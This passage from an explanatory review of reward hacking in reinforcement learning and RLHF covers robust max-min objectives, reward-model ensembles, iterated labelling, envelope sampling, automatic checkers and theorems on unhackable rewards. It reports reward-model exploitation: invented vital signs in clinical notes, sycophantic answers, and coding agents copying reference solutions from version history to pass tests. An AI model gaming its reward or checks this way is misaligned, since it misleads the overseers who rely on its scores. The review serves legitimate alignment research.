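4. Split the shift w − 1 in the same way. The part that follows r̂ has size E₀[(w − 1) · r̂] = E_π[r̂]. The mean square of the whole shift is χ², so by Pythagoras the remainder has mean square χ² − E_π[r̂]².
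5. Only this remainder can be correlated with u. The adversary does most damage by making u point in exactly the opposite direction.

The result is

worst-case return = c · E_π[r̂] − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − E_π[r̂]²)

The worst case over rewards is now a penalty on distribution shift, so the objective no longer includes an adversary, and the designer can maximise it by ordinary reinforcement learning with an estimate of w. The set of rewards is not rectangular, because the correlation ties together the rewards of all state-action pairs. When the dynamics are uncertain, such coupling can make even a single policy's worst case intractable to compute. Here a formula gives the worst case, because the return is linear in the reward.

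The formula penalises only the part of the shift that does not match the learned reward. In the three-outcome example, moving from equal shares to two-thirds A and one-third B changes w by +1, 0 and −1, which matches the learned reward exactly. The penalty is therefore zero, and the worst-case return is 0.41 standard deviations, or 1/3 on the original scale. ORPO's lower bound for the same policy is 0.22. It holds for every reward in the set, so the exact worst case cannot be below it.

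The two objectives also respond differently to a weak proxy. The weight of the penalty relative to the learned return is √(1 − c²) in ORPO and √(1 − c²)/c in the max-min objective. These weights are similar at c = 0.9 (0.44 and 0.48) but far apart at c = 0.1 (1.0 and 9.9).

Both objectives heavily penalise a new policy for behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy and 1 in 10 under the new one, which adds about 100 to χ². Even at c = 0.9, the penalty is then about 4.4 standard deviations if none of the shift follows the learned reward. The penalty grows without limit as the reference probability falls towards zero. If the reference policy never visits a pair, the correlation constrains nothing there, so there is no bound. A language model usually gives every possible response some tiny probability, so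 a bound exists, but it can be far too weak to be useful.

### Max-min training against ORPO

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in the same five kinds of environment. In four of them, the proxy is a handwritten formula. For example, the pandemic proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns, and the grid world proxy rewards a robot for standing at a sprinkler instead of for watering tomatoes. The fifth, a language model test, uses a reward model with 70 million parameters as the learned reward and one with 8 billion as a stand-in for the true reward.

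| Environment | True return: reference | True return: ORPO | True return: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

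The worst-case columns are in standard deviations and exclude state-action pairs that appear new to the reference policy. Max-min training has the better worst case in every environment, as expected, since it optimises the worst case. Liu and colleagues also chose c in each environment to make the worst case as high as possible. On the true reward, ORPO is ahead in three environments and max-min in two.

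In the traffic and pandemic simulations, they also drew 1,000 random rewards at each of several correlations and averaged each policy's return over them. The max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. This is better evidence of robustness than the worst-case column because it does not depend on a single extreme reward.

ORPO did poorly partly because its discriminator was undertrained. When Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator for longer, the share of the ORPO traffic policy's behaviour that looked entirely new fell from 0.038% to 0.018%, compared with zero for the max-min policy. With this longer training, ORPO had the best worst-case result in the tomato world, at −1.09, although the max-min policy visited fewer unseen pairs.

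The reference policy has a worst-case return of zero on this scale, because every reward in the set averages zero under it. All the trained policies in the table have negative worst-case returns, so the theorem does not guarantee that any of them improves on the reference policy, and a designer who cared only about this worst case would not have trained at all. Nearly all of the trained policies still did better than the reference policy on the true reward.

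Knowing more about the true reward improves the worst case. If the designer knows that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars, the adversary can choose only the weights. A version of the method that uses this knowledge reached worst-case results of +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic simulation. These fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the adversary could also use features of the true reward that were missing from the proxy.

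The designer must also supply c, and the results depend heavily on it. In the glucose simulation, the true return was −33,300 with c = 0.8 but −169,300 with c = 0.1, far below the reference policy. In theory a low c should keep the policy near the reference, so the poor result suggests errors in the training or in the estimates of w. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose c without access to the true reward. They suggest labelling a sample of the reference policy's outputs and calculating a confidence interval for c, or minimising regret over a range of values. With 100 independent labels and a sample correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.79, and the max-min penalty is nearly twice as heavy at the lower end as at the upper.

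### Pessimism through several reward models

A single correlation measures how reliable the learned reward is overall, but doesn't show which of its scores to doubt. To identify those scores, designers often train an ensemble of several reward models that differ in their random starting point, their sample of the data or their final layers. The models should agree where the data determine the answer, but may disagree where they have to extrapolate.

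Reward models fitted to the same comparisons disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads trained on the same data on one frozen language model. On four sets of test prompts, the variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4. Such disagreement is more useful with some models than with others. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ensembles with Bayesian methods, finds that the size and initialisation of the underlying model matter most. Most earlier work started from generic language models and could have done better with models already tuned to score responses.

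Designers have combined the scores in three main ways: by taking the mean, by taking the minimum, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. An adversary may reweight the models towards those with low scores, but pays a price λ for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The lowest value that it can reach is the effective reward:

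effective reward = −λ · log( average over models of exp(−score/λ) )

This is the same calculation as for an adversary who reweights next states under a penalty λ, with scores in place of state values. When λ is very large, the adversary barely changes the weights, and the result approaches the mean. As λ approaches zero, the adversary shifts all the weight to the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ.

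Suppose eight models give a response a score of 2 and two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, the minimum is −2 and the variance is 2.56.

| λ | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At λ = 10 the variance rule is a good approximation. At λ = 1 it is not pessimistic enough, and at λ = 0.25 it gives −3.92, which is below the score of every model in the ensemble. The exact formula can never fall below the lowest score. The variance rule fails here because the scores form two separate groups, far from a normal distribution. A split like this may be the warning a designer wants from an ensemble.

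Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because a few models provide little information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

They also set λ equal to the weight of the KL penalty in language model training, which is 1/β when β is the optimisation pressure, so harder optimisation automatically brings more pessimism. They do this for simplicity, and the two weights need not be equal. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper reverses both minus signs in the formula, so that disagreement raises the effective reward, to 1.78 in the example at λ = 1. Uncertainty by itself therefore does not require pessimism. The argument for subtracting is that training will push the policy towards the models' mistakes.

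In their language model test, Liu and colleagues found that an ensemble of five reward models reached a true return of 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min training. They conclude that ensembles alone are not enough. But they averaged the five scores, which ignores disagreement between the models, so the result is weak evidence about pessimistic ensembles.

### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement between reward models reveals only errors that the models don't share. Ten models fitted to the same comparisons might all overrate apologies. They would then agree on a high score for an apologetic response, and the mean, the minimum and the effective reward would all be too high.

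Afrin and Shihab (2026) make this objection precise in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They write each model's score as the true quality plus an error, part of which may be common to all the models. Averaging reduces the individual errors but not the common part, and disagreement depends only on the individual errors. No analysis of the scores can separate the common error from the true quality, because if a response is worse by some amount and the common error is higher by the same amount, every score is unchanged.

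Adding more reward models of the same kind improves accuracy little, because their errors are correlated. If the errors of J models have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the models' average score is as accurate as the average of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. At ρ = 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 2.

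Optimisation makes these errors matter more. Afrin and Shihab consider a program that generates K responses and picks the one with the highest average score across the reward models. If the errors in that average have variance v and no heavy tails, the chosen response is overrated by at most √(2v · log K) on average, apart from any offset common to all responses to the prompt. When K = 100 and each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, this limit is 0.96 for ten models with independent errors. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit rises to 2.25, and even infinitely many models would reduce it only to 2.15.

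There is evidence that real models share errors. Afrin and Shihab cite 2023 experiments in which all members of a reward model ensemble shared some errors, although ensembles still reduced overoptimisation. Those ensembles worked better when their members already differed before being fitted to preferences. Afrin and Shihab also cite two 2025 studies that found correlated failures across large model families, so using models from different suppliers may not solve the problem.

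Disagreement between reward models is also less informative on ordinary outputs than on extreme ones. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the score of a third model, used as a proxy for the true reward. On ordinary responses the correlation was −0.05, so penalising disagreement there would mostly add noise. On responses from a policy trained to find high disagreement, it was −0.70. This supports ensembles as a defence against extreme outputs that exploit one model. It cannot show how ensembles handle shared errors, because a search for disagreement misses responses that both models overrate equally.

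Methods that rely on disagreement therefore need an assumption about shared errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when annotators do, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The method explicitly assumes that the expected reward error is no larger than some increasing function of both kinds of disagreement. A shared error can break this assumption because it can be large even when the estimates and the annotators agree. The tests used small benchmarks and simulated annotators, so they are weak evidence that the assumption holds for human judgements.

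A penalty on distribution shift does not have this weakness in the same form, because it grows as the policy moves away from the reference, whether or not the reward models agree about the new outputs. But the penalty depends on the correlation c, which a designer cannot learn from the reward models alone. If the reward models share an error on familiar outputs, their agreement with one another will overstate their agreement with the true reward.

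Both approaches therefore need an outside measure of quality, which will have its own errors. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in a single outside measure looks exactly like an error shared by all the models. They propose using two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. The covariance between the models' apparent errors measured against one and those measured against the other then equals the covariance of their real errors. They suggest pairing measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge model, because two similar language models are likely to make the same mistakes.

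## The case for repairing the reward and widening the training

A penalty on distribution shift keeps the policy away from errors in the learned reward, but the errors remain. Some researchers would rather find and correct them so that training can go further without harm. They focus on the outputs the policy will produce after optimisation, because ordinary outputs may reveal almost none of the errors. In the rare-error example, one output in a thousand was bad before training and 96% were bad afterwards.

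Testing the starting policy for reward exploits does not reliably predict how soon they will dominate during training. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a policy that often exploits its reward before training can take longer to reach that point. Another policy may show almost no such behaviour at first, then discover an exploit during training and amplify it quickly. The timing also varies with the training recipe, even for the same starting policy.

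Most of the methods below address uncertainty about the reward. Randomised environments, which come last, address uncertainty about the dynamics.

### Fresh comparisons on the current policy

The most direct repair is to repeat the whole procedure. Annotators compare outputs of the newly trained policy, engineers refit the reward model on those comparisons, and training starts again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a reward model with 7 billion stood in for human annotators. After one round, the true score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, but after four rounds with a restart each time, the score stayed positive even at that divergence. Most variants gained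 little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, largely because it gave the reward model more data. A pooled sample no bigger than one round's data did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Restarting each training run from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, the average true score never rose above zero in the last two rounds, because that policy had become too predictable to recover even with a better reward.

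Some error is likely to remain after any number of rounds, because the comparisons cover the previous policy's outputs and the refitted reward leads the next policy to produce different ones. In every round, the learned and true scores diverged again once the policy had moved well beyond the reward model's data. Human annotators may also do worse than simulated ones, since they disagree with one another and can miss subtle faults.

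The same approach can repair a handwritten reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction to the designer's formula. Each round of the method trains a policy on the corrected reward, collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, and refits the correction. If the policy's trajectory loses a comparison even though the formula scored it higher, the formula may have overrated the loser or underrated the winner. The method favours lowering the loser's reward, because most known exploits involve overrated behaviour. It also discourages changes where the formula already ranked a pair correctly.

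They prove that if a round leaves the optimal policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. In this case, the corrected reward is already consistent with every recorded comparison between the two policies. If the reference were really better, the corrected reward would have to rank it above the policy that is optimal under that reward, which is impossible. The proof assumes exact optimisation, noiseless preferences of a particular kind and a comparison of every relevant pair of trajectories.

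In the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato simulations, no alternative outperformed the method after the first round of preferences. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and the occupancy penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. The comparison is not quite fair, because the method received preferences generated from the true reward, while a penalty on the original formula used none. But the method also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy, which would be a poor policy for a penalty to keep the agent close to.

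McKinney and colleagues found that learned rewards can fail when someone uses them to train a new policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their repaired rewards could reliably train new policies with different random seeds. Longer optimisation gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but in the glucose simulation it eventually made the policy worse.

### Envelope sampling

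Each round of fresh comparisons requires a new batch of labels and another training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a designer who can collect only one small batch of expert labels and will use it to correct the learned reward before the final optimisation. Their method, envelope sampling, selects outputs for labelling that the final policy might produce often, given the designer's uncertainty about the true reward.

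Take every reward function f that counts as close to the current learned reward. Exponential reweighting turns each one into an optimised policy π_f. The envelope of an output y is the highest probability that any of these policies gives it, and dividing by the total Z turns the envelope into a distribution from which to draw outputs for labelling:

envelope(y) = max over f of π_f(y)

ρ*(y) = envelope(y) / Z, where Z = Σ over y of envelope(y)

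This distribution minimizes the worst-case coverage ratio, and their bound on regret is proportional to that ratio. For any labelling distribution ρ, the largest value of envelope(y)/ρ(y) is at least its average under ρ, which is Z. Under ρ* the ratio equals Z for every output, so no distribution has a lower worst-case ratio.

The maximum over rewards has a closed form. Let s be the probability of an output under the policy optimised for the current learned reward. Suppose the candidate rewards differ from the learned one by an amount whose standard deviation under that policy is at most M, and whose values for any two outputs are at most D apart. The candidate that most favours a given output raises the reward of that output alone, by

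σ(s) = min( M/√(s(1 − s)), D )

Raising one output's reward by σ multiplies its odds by exp(βσ), so

envelope = s / ( s + (1 − s) · exp(−βσ(s)) )

Dividing the envelope by s gives a weight w(s) between 1 and exp(βD) that is larger for rarer outputs. With σ = D and βD = 3, the weight is 1.9 for an output with probability 0.5 and 19.7 for one with probability 0.001.

The designer can draw from the envelope by rejection sampling, which means training a policy on the uncorrected reward, sampling outputs from it, and keeping each with probability w(s)/exp(βD). With the numbers above, the sampler keeps 9% of draws of the common output and 98% of draws of the rare one. The method requires only the probability of each output, which a language model provides.

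When βD is large, the sampler rejects almost everything. In one simulation with only five possible outputs, it would have needed about 240,000 draws for each sample it kept. The alternative is to train a separate sampler on the learned reward plus a bonus of (1/β) · log w(s). Dandapanthula and colleagues have shown that this works in cases small enough to enumerate, but have not yet shown it for a full language model.

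The theory assumes that both the true reward and the corrected reward lie within the limits M and D of the current learned reward. The authors acknowledge that designers usually cannot verify this. If the learned reward underrates some rare kind of output by more than D allows, the envelope may hardly include that output. In the clinical experiment below, the authors tuned D until the sampler kept about 80% of its draws, so D reflected the amount of sampling required more than any knowledge of the true reward.

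### How many labels a rare error needs

The rare-error example shows how much the choice of outputs can matter. Split the bad outputs into K = 100 equally likely kinds with a total probability of ε = 0.001, treat all good outputs as one, and let β = 10. Suppose that a label corrects the score of one kind and has no effect on the others.

Each of the 100 kinds of bad output has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in a draw from the base model, so 10,000 labeled draws would include about ten bad outputs. Correcting ten kinds would reduce the share of bad outputs after training only from 96% to 95%, because training shifts weight to the uncorrected kinds. Even if 95 kinds were corrected, the other five would make up 52% of outputs.

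The designer therefore needs to find nearly all the kinds. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which seeing each of K equally likely items takes about K log K draws. A fraction ε of draws from the base model are bad, so sampling from it takes about (K/ε) log K labels, or 460,000. At this optimisation pressure, the envelope gives nearly equal probability to the good output and to each bad kind, so sampling from the envelope takes about K log K labels, or 460. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that both counts have the right order of magnitude, and that any labelling distribution requires at least order K log K labels to succeed.

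These counts are too high when repairs generalise. If labelling one invented blood pressure reading leads the reward model to penalise all of them, a few labels may be enough. The counts are too low when there are many different good outputs, because the envelope also gives weight to harmless rare outputs. In simulations with four bad outputs, the number of labels needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of possible outputs.

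### Clinical notes and sycophancy

In the first experiment, a language model with 4 billion parameters wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor's appointments. A second model, the judge, scored each note for completeness against a checklist that included vital signs. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The first model invented a blood pressure of 120/80 and figures for four other vital signs, and the judge gave the note full marks.

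Dandapanthula and colleagues chose eight notes and had a stronger model label them in place of physicians. They asked another model to rewrite the judge's checklist in response to the labels, then trained the note-writer on the new scores. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

| After 128 training updates | Before training | Labels from base model | Envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|
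| Quality according to the stronger model (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Completeness according to the original judge (0 to 1) | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The envelope labels prevented the damage but did not clearly make the notes better than they were before training. The difference in quality between the two sets of labels was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The new checklists from both sets included warnings against unsupported claims, but those from envelope labels gave the lowest score for any invented numerical vital sign, while those from base-model labels only capped or reduced the score. No physician reviewed the notes, so the result depends on how well the stronger model judges them.

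The sycophancy experiment uses trivia questions with known answers, so errors can be measured objectively. Optimising for agreement with the user had raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the reward with 256 labels on answers drawn from the base model lowered the rate only to 33.5%, while the same number of labels on answers drawn from the envelope lowered it to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model, a ratio of at least 31. This is close to the 1/ε that the theory predicts for an ε of 3.1%.

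Labelling samples from the policy optimised for the uncorrected reward, without any reweighting, is simpler and did nearly as well in these tasks. After 64 updates in the clinical task, it gave a quality of 0.680, compared with 0.666 for the envelope and 0.589 for the base model. In the sycophancy task, it led to an error rate of 4.8% after 256 labels.

Reweighting should matter more when the learned reward overrates some bad outputs more than others. At β = 10, a bad output that scores 0.5 less than another becomes about 150 times rarer relative to it, so samples from the optimised policy may miss it. Correcting the worst error then only shifts training to the next one. In a small simulation of this kind, regret was about 4.0 without any correction. It stayed above 3.4 with 64 labels from the optimised policy, but fell below 0.2 with 64 envelope labels. The evidence from language models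 therefore supports labelling the outputs that optimisation favours, but gives less support for the envelope's particular weights.

### Repairs without new human labels

A program can also search for overrated outputs directly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to write responses that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. The researchers keep the responses with the largest gaps between the two scores, pair each with an ordinary response, and mark the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the adversary no longer succeeded.

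The search found flaws in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the adversary's response was worse in 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model, so the automatic labels are usually, but not always, right.

With the retrained reward models, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In a test with a simulated true reward, their peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality began to decline later. The procedure used about three times as much compute as ordinary training. Adding more adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. The search also misses errors that both reward models share.

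*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* updates the reward model at every step of policy training. The reward model takes the policy's internal activations as input along with its text, and is trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. The method raised win rates on a standard chat benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0% over the same training without it. But the reward model's own scores determine which response counts as better. If it scores apologies too highly, an apologetic response will often be labeled the better one, and training on that label will reinforce the error. These updates can help the reward model adapt as the policy changes, but they add no new information about what people want.

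### Automatic checkers

A program can check the answers to some tasks. For mathematics, it can compare the final answer in a response with the known answer, and for software, it can run tests. Designers can use the result as the reward instead of a learned reward.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a checker with a reward model for mathematics. When the checker accepted a response, it was right 96% of the time, but it accepted only 63% of correct responses because it could not parse many answer formats. The reward model, which was also given the known answer, had an overall accuracy of 89% on the same benchmark, against the checker's 80%.

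The order was reversed when the checker and the fixed reward model were used as training signals. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 54.9% on five mathematics tests before training. Training on the checker raised this to 57.5%, while training on the reward model lowered it to 38.9%. The policy trained on the reward model had learned to get near-maximum rewards whether or not its answers were correct. The checker probably did better because its mistakes were mostly rejections of correct answers, which give a policy little to exploit.

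Hong and colleagues then combined the two. They scored responses with the reward model but updated it throughout training. Responses that the checker had accepted served as good examples, and deliberately corrupted versions served as bad ones. This reached 58.0%, well above the fixed reward model but only half a point above the checker alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from the checker. The method also needs tasks with verifiable answers, which excludes most cases where designers use human judgements.

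Policies can also exploit checkers. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that some coding agents, during training, searched the project's version history for the reference solution instead of solving the task. A solution copied this way can pass every test. The researchers responded in part by blocking network access except to approved services, which changed the environment but not the checker.

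### Randomised environments

Domain randomisation varies a simulator's physical parameters. For language model agents, designers can write programs that generate whole tasks. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) used generated tasks and four versions of the reward to train agents to gain administrator rights on Linux machines.

Success on held-out tasks peaked at 87% to 90%, depending on the reward. After 1,000 training steps it had fallen to between 75% and 87%, while success on the training tasks stayed high. Each test had only 100 runs, so choosing the best checkpoint probably exaggerates the peaks, but success fell for all four rewards. The agents appear to have learned peculiarities of the training tasks, even though a program could generate many such tasks.

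Like an uncertainty set, a task generator covers only the variation its designer thought to include. It also gives no guarantee for the worst environment, because the policy maximises its average return. Randomisation does not correct the reward either. If blocking an on-ramp raises the average speed on every simulated highway, the policy will learn to block on-ramps on all of them.

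## The case for limiting how far any imperfect reward is optimised

Repairing a learned reward removes some of its errors, but designers cannot show that none remain. A fourth group of researchers therefore assumes that every learned reward is wrong somewhere, and limits either how hard training optimises the reward or which policies training can reach. Their main argument is a theorem that if a learned reward differs from the true one in more than scale, some change of policy raises the learned return and lowers the true return.

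### The unhackability theorem

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if one policy has a higher return than another under the first reward but a lower return under the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. A designer could optimise an unhackable learned reward by any method and for any length of time, because the true return would never fall when the learned return rose.

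Whether such a reward exists depends on which policies the comparison includes. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the learned reward omits the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable as long as each policy cleans a fixed set of rooms. If the learned reward also omits the bedroom, cleaning only the attic earns a higher learned reward than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, but a lower true reward.

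Even the first case fails if the robot can choose its actions at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time, and otherwise does nothing, earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the learned reward and 1 under the true one.

Under the theorem, if a policy set contains an open set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on it only if they rank all its policies identically. A policy set contains an open set if it includes some policy and all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to it. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return.

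It is not enough for the rewards to rank single actions identically, as a choice between three actions shows:

| Choice | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.45, otherwise action 3 | 0.9 | 1.35 |

Both rewards rank the actions in the same order, but the mixture scores higher than action 2 under the learned reward and lower under the true one.

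The proof relies on the fact that return is linear in the occupancy measure:

1. Pick a policy inside the open set. The policies that tie with it under a given reward form a flat surface through its occupancy measure, with higher returns on one side and lower returns on the other. Each of the two rewards has such a surface.
2. If the two surfaces cross, there is a wedge between them where the learned return is higher and the true return is lower. The open set extends in every direction, so it contains policies in that wedge, and the rewards are hackable. For unhackable rewards, the surfaces must coincide.
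3. Because return is linear, all the other tie surfaces of a reward are parallel to this one. Any two policies that tie under one reward therefore tie under the other. Since unhackable rewards also never rank a pair in opposite ways, their rankings are identical.

With three actions, the policies form a triangle with one action at each corner. For each reward, the policies that tie with action 2 lie on a line from its corner to the opposite edge. The line for the true reward meets that edge where action 1 has probability 1/2, and the line for the learned reward meets it where action 1 has probability 1/3. Every mixture of actions 1 and 3 between those two points is a reversal, meaning that the two rewards rank it and action 2 in opposite orders.

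An unhackable learned return must therefore equal the true return up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Restricting training to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove this requirement, because both sets of policies contain open sets.

By contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that for almost any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is a non-trivial, unhackable reward that ranks the policies differently. If we gradually change the true reward into its negative, the ranking first changes when two policies tie. At that point, the new reward no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it has not reversed the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a later paper, adds a condition missing from the original statement: the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line.

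Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit the set of possible policies, control the amount of optimisation, or stop relying on reward optimisation altogether.

### When the dynamics are learned

Some programs plan with a world model, a learned model of the dynamics. Here the reward is correct but the dynamics are uncertain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in reality.

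The earlier proof does not carry over when the model's dynamics differ from the real ones. It represents each policy by a single occupancy measure and draws both tie surfaces through that point, but each policy now has one occupancy measure in the model and another in reality. Return is also not linear in the transition probabilities.

The new proof works directly with the policy's action probabilities. In a finite environment, return is a ratio of two polynomials in those probabilities, so it has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. If the gradients for the model and for reality point in different directions at some policy, then some small change to that policy raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality, which is a reversal.

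Otherwise, the two gradients point the same way throughout an open set. They must then point the same way for all policies, because the values of such a ratio on any small region determine it everywhere, so the two rankings are identical. Therefore, if a policy set contains an open set, every non-trivial world model is exploitable unless it ranks the policies exactly as reality does. The same argument works for two rewards, which gives Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case.

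The theorem that guarantees an imperfect but unexploitable reward on a finite policy set has no counterpart for world models. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward of 1 at every step whatever the dynamics, another always earns 0, and the third always falls in between. Every world model therefore ranks these policies as reality does, so there is no imperfect but unexploitable model of the kind the theorem guarantees for rewards. The counterexample shows a limit of the analogy between rewards and world models more than a danger, since no model could mislead a designer about how these policies rank. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee a useful, unexploitable model on a finite set.

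It does give a safe planning horizon. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon. Let δ be the largest amount of next-state probability that the model misplaces for any state-action pair. Call the model ε-exploitable if it reverses some pair of policies whose returns differ by more than ε both in the model and in reality. This cannot happen if

h ≤ ½ · [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

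The proof starts from a known upper bound, h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), on the gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return. If the model and reality rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε, the errors for the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one must exceed ε. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the horizon in the formula.

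The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, because a simple case reaches the limit. The starting state gives a reward of 1 per step. One action always stays there, the other has a 0.01 probability of leaving permanently, and the model swaps the two. At γ = 0.9 the better action is worth 10 and the worse one 9.17, so the mistake lowers the return by 0.83. At γ = 0.99 they are worth 100 and 50.25, so the same 1% error loses about half the return. As a rough rule, the limit on a reversal grows with h²δ, so planning ten times further ahead may require a model that is a hundred times more accurate.

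### Early stopping

When the reward is uncertain, a designer can stop training before the true return falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why the true return often rises first. The possible occupancy measures form a convex shape with flat faces, and each reward is a direction within it. Training initially moves in the learned reward's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true return rises too.

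Eventually the policy reaches a face of the shape and can go no further in that direction. Training then continues along the face, and if the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward, the true return starts to fall while the learned return is still rising. This can happen at each further face, because the direction changes again.

Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the learned and true rewards. If training is moving at an angle φ to the learned reward, its angle to the true reward may be as large as φ + θ, so the true return may fall once this sum exceeds 90°. The designer can find φ from the learned reward alone, because the learned return rises by ‖r̂‖ · cos φ per unit of distance, where ‖r̂‖ is the length of the learned reward as a vector. Training should stop when

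gain in learned return per unit of distance < ‖r̂‖ · sin θ

With θ = 30°, this means stopping when the rate of gain falls below half its highest possible value. If the rate only declines during training, as it does under exact steepest ascent, the policy at that point has the best worst-case true return of any in the run.

Karwowski and colleagues also bound the regret. With both rewards scaled to length 1,

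regret ≤ (diameter of the shape) − (distance moved) · cos θ

The best policy can be better than the starting policy by at most the diameter. While training moves straight along the learned reward, each unit of distance adds at least cos θ to the true return. If the rule stops training almost at once, the bound guarantees very little.

They tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated ones, with random pairs of rewards. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were close. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than θ, and occupancy measures are hard to estimate in large environments.

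A similar method exists for language models that use best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward. A larger n means more optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once.

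Suppose that a response's true reward equals its percentile under the learned reward, except that the top 5% of responses are worth 0. If we generate several responses and keep the one with the highest learned reward, the average true reward rises from 0.45 with one response to a peak of 0.62 with four, then drops to 0.07 with fifty. HedgeTune, a method proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, finds this peak, but it needs both learned and true scores for some responses.

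Making the choice partly random also limits optimisation. In a simulation where the learned reward was wrong only for the top 5% of responses, Khalaf and colleagues chose randomly among the n responses, favouring those with higher scores. With the best amount of randomness, this gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a noisy selection rule designed to protect the privacy of the training data. If the learned reward's errors are normally distributed, the amount by which it overestimates the chosen response grows without limit as n increases under ordinary best-of-n, but approaches a finite value under the noisy rule.

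### Quantilisation

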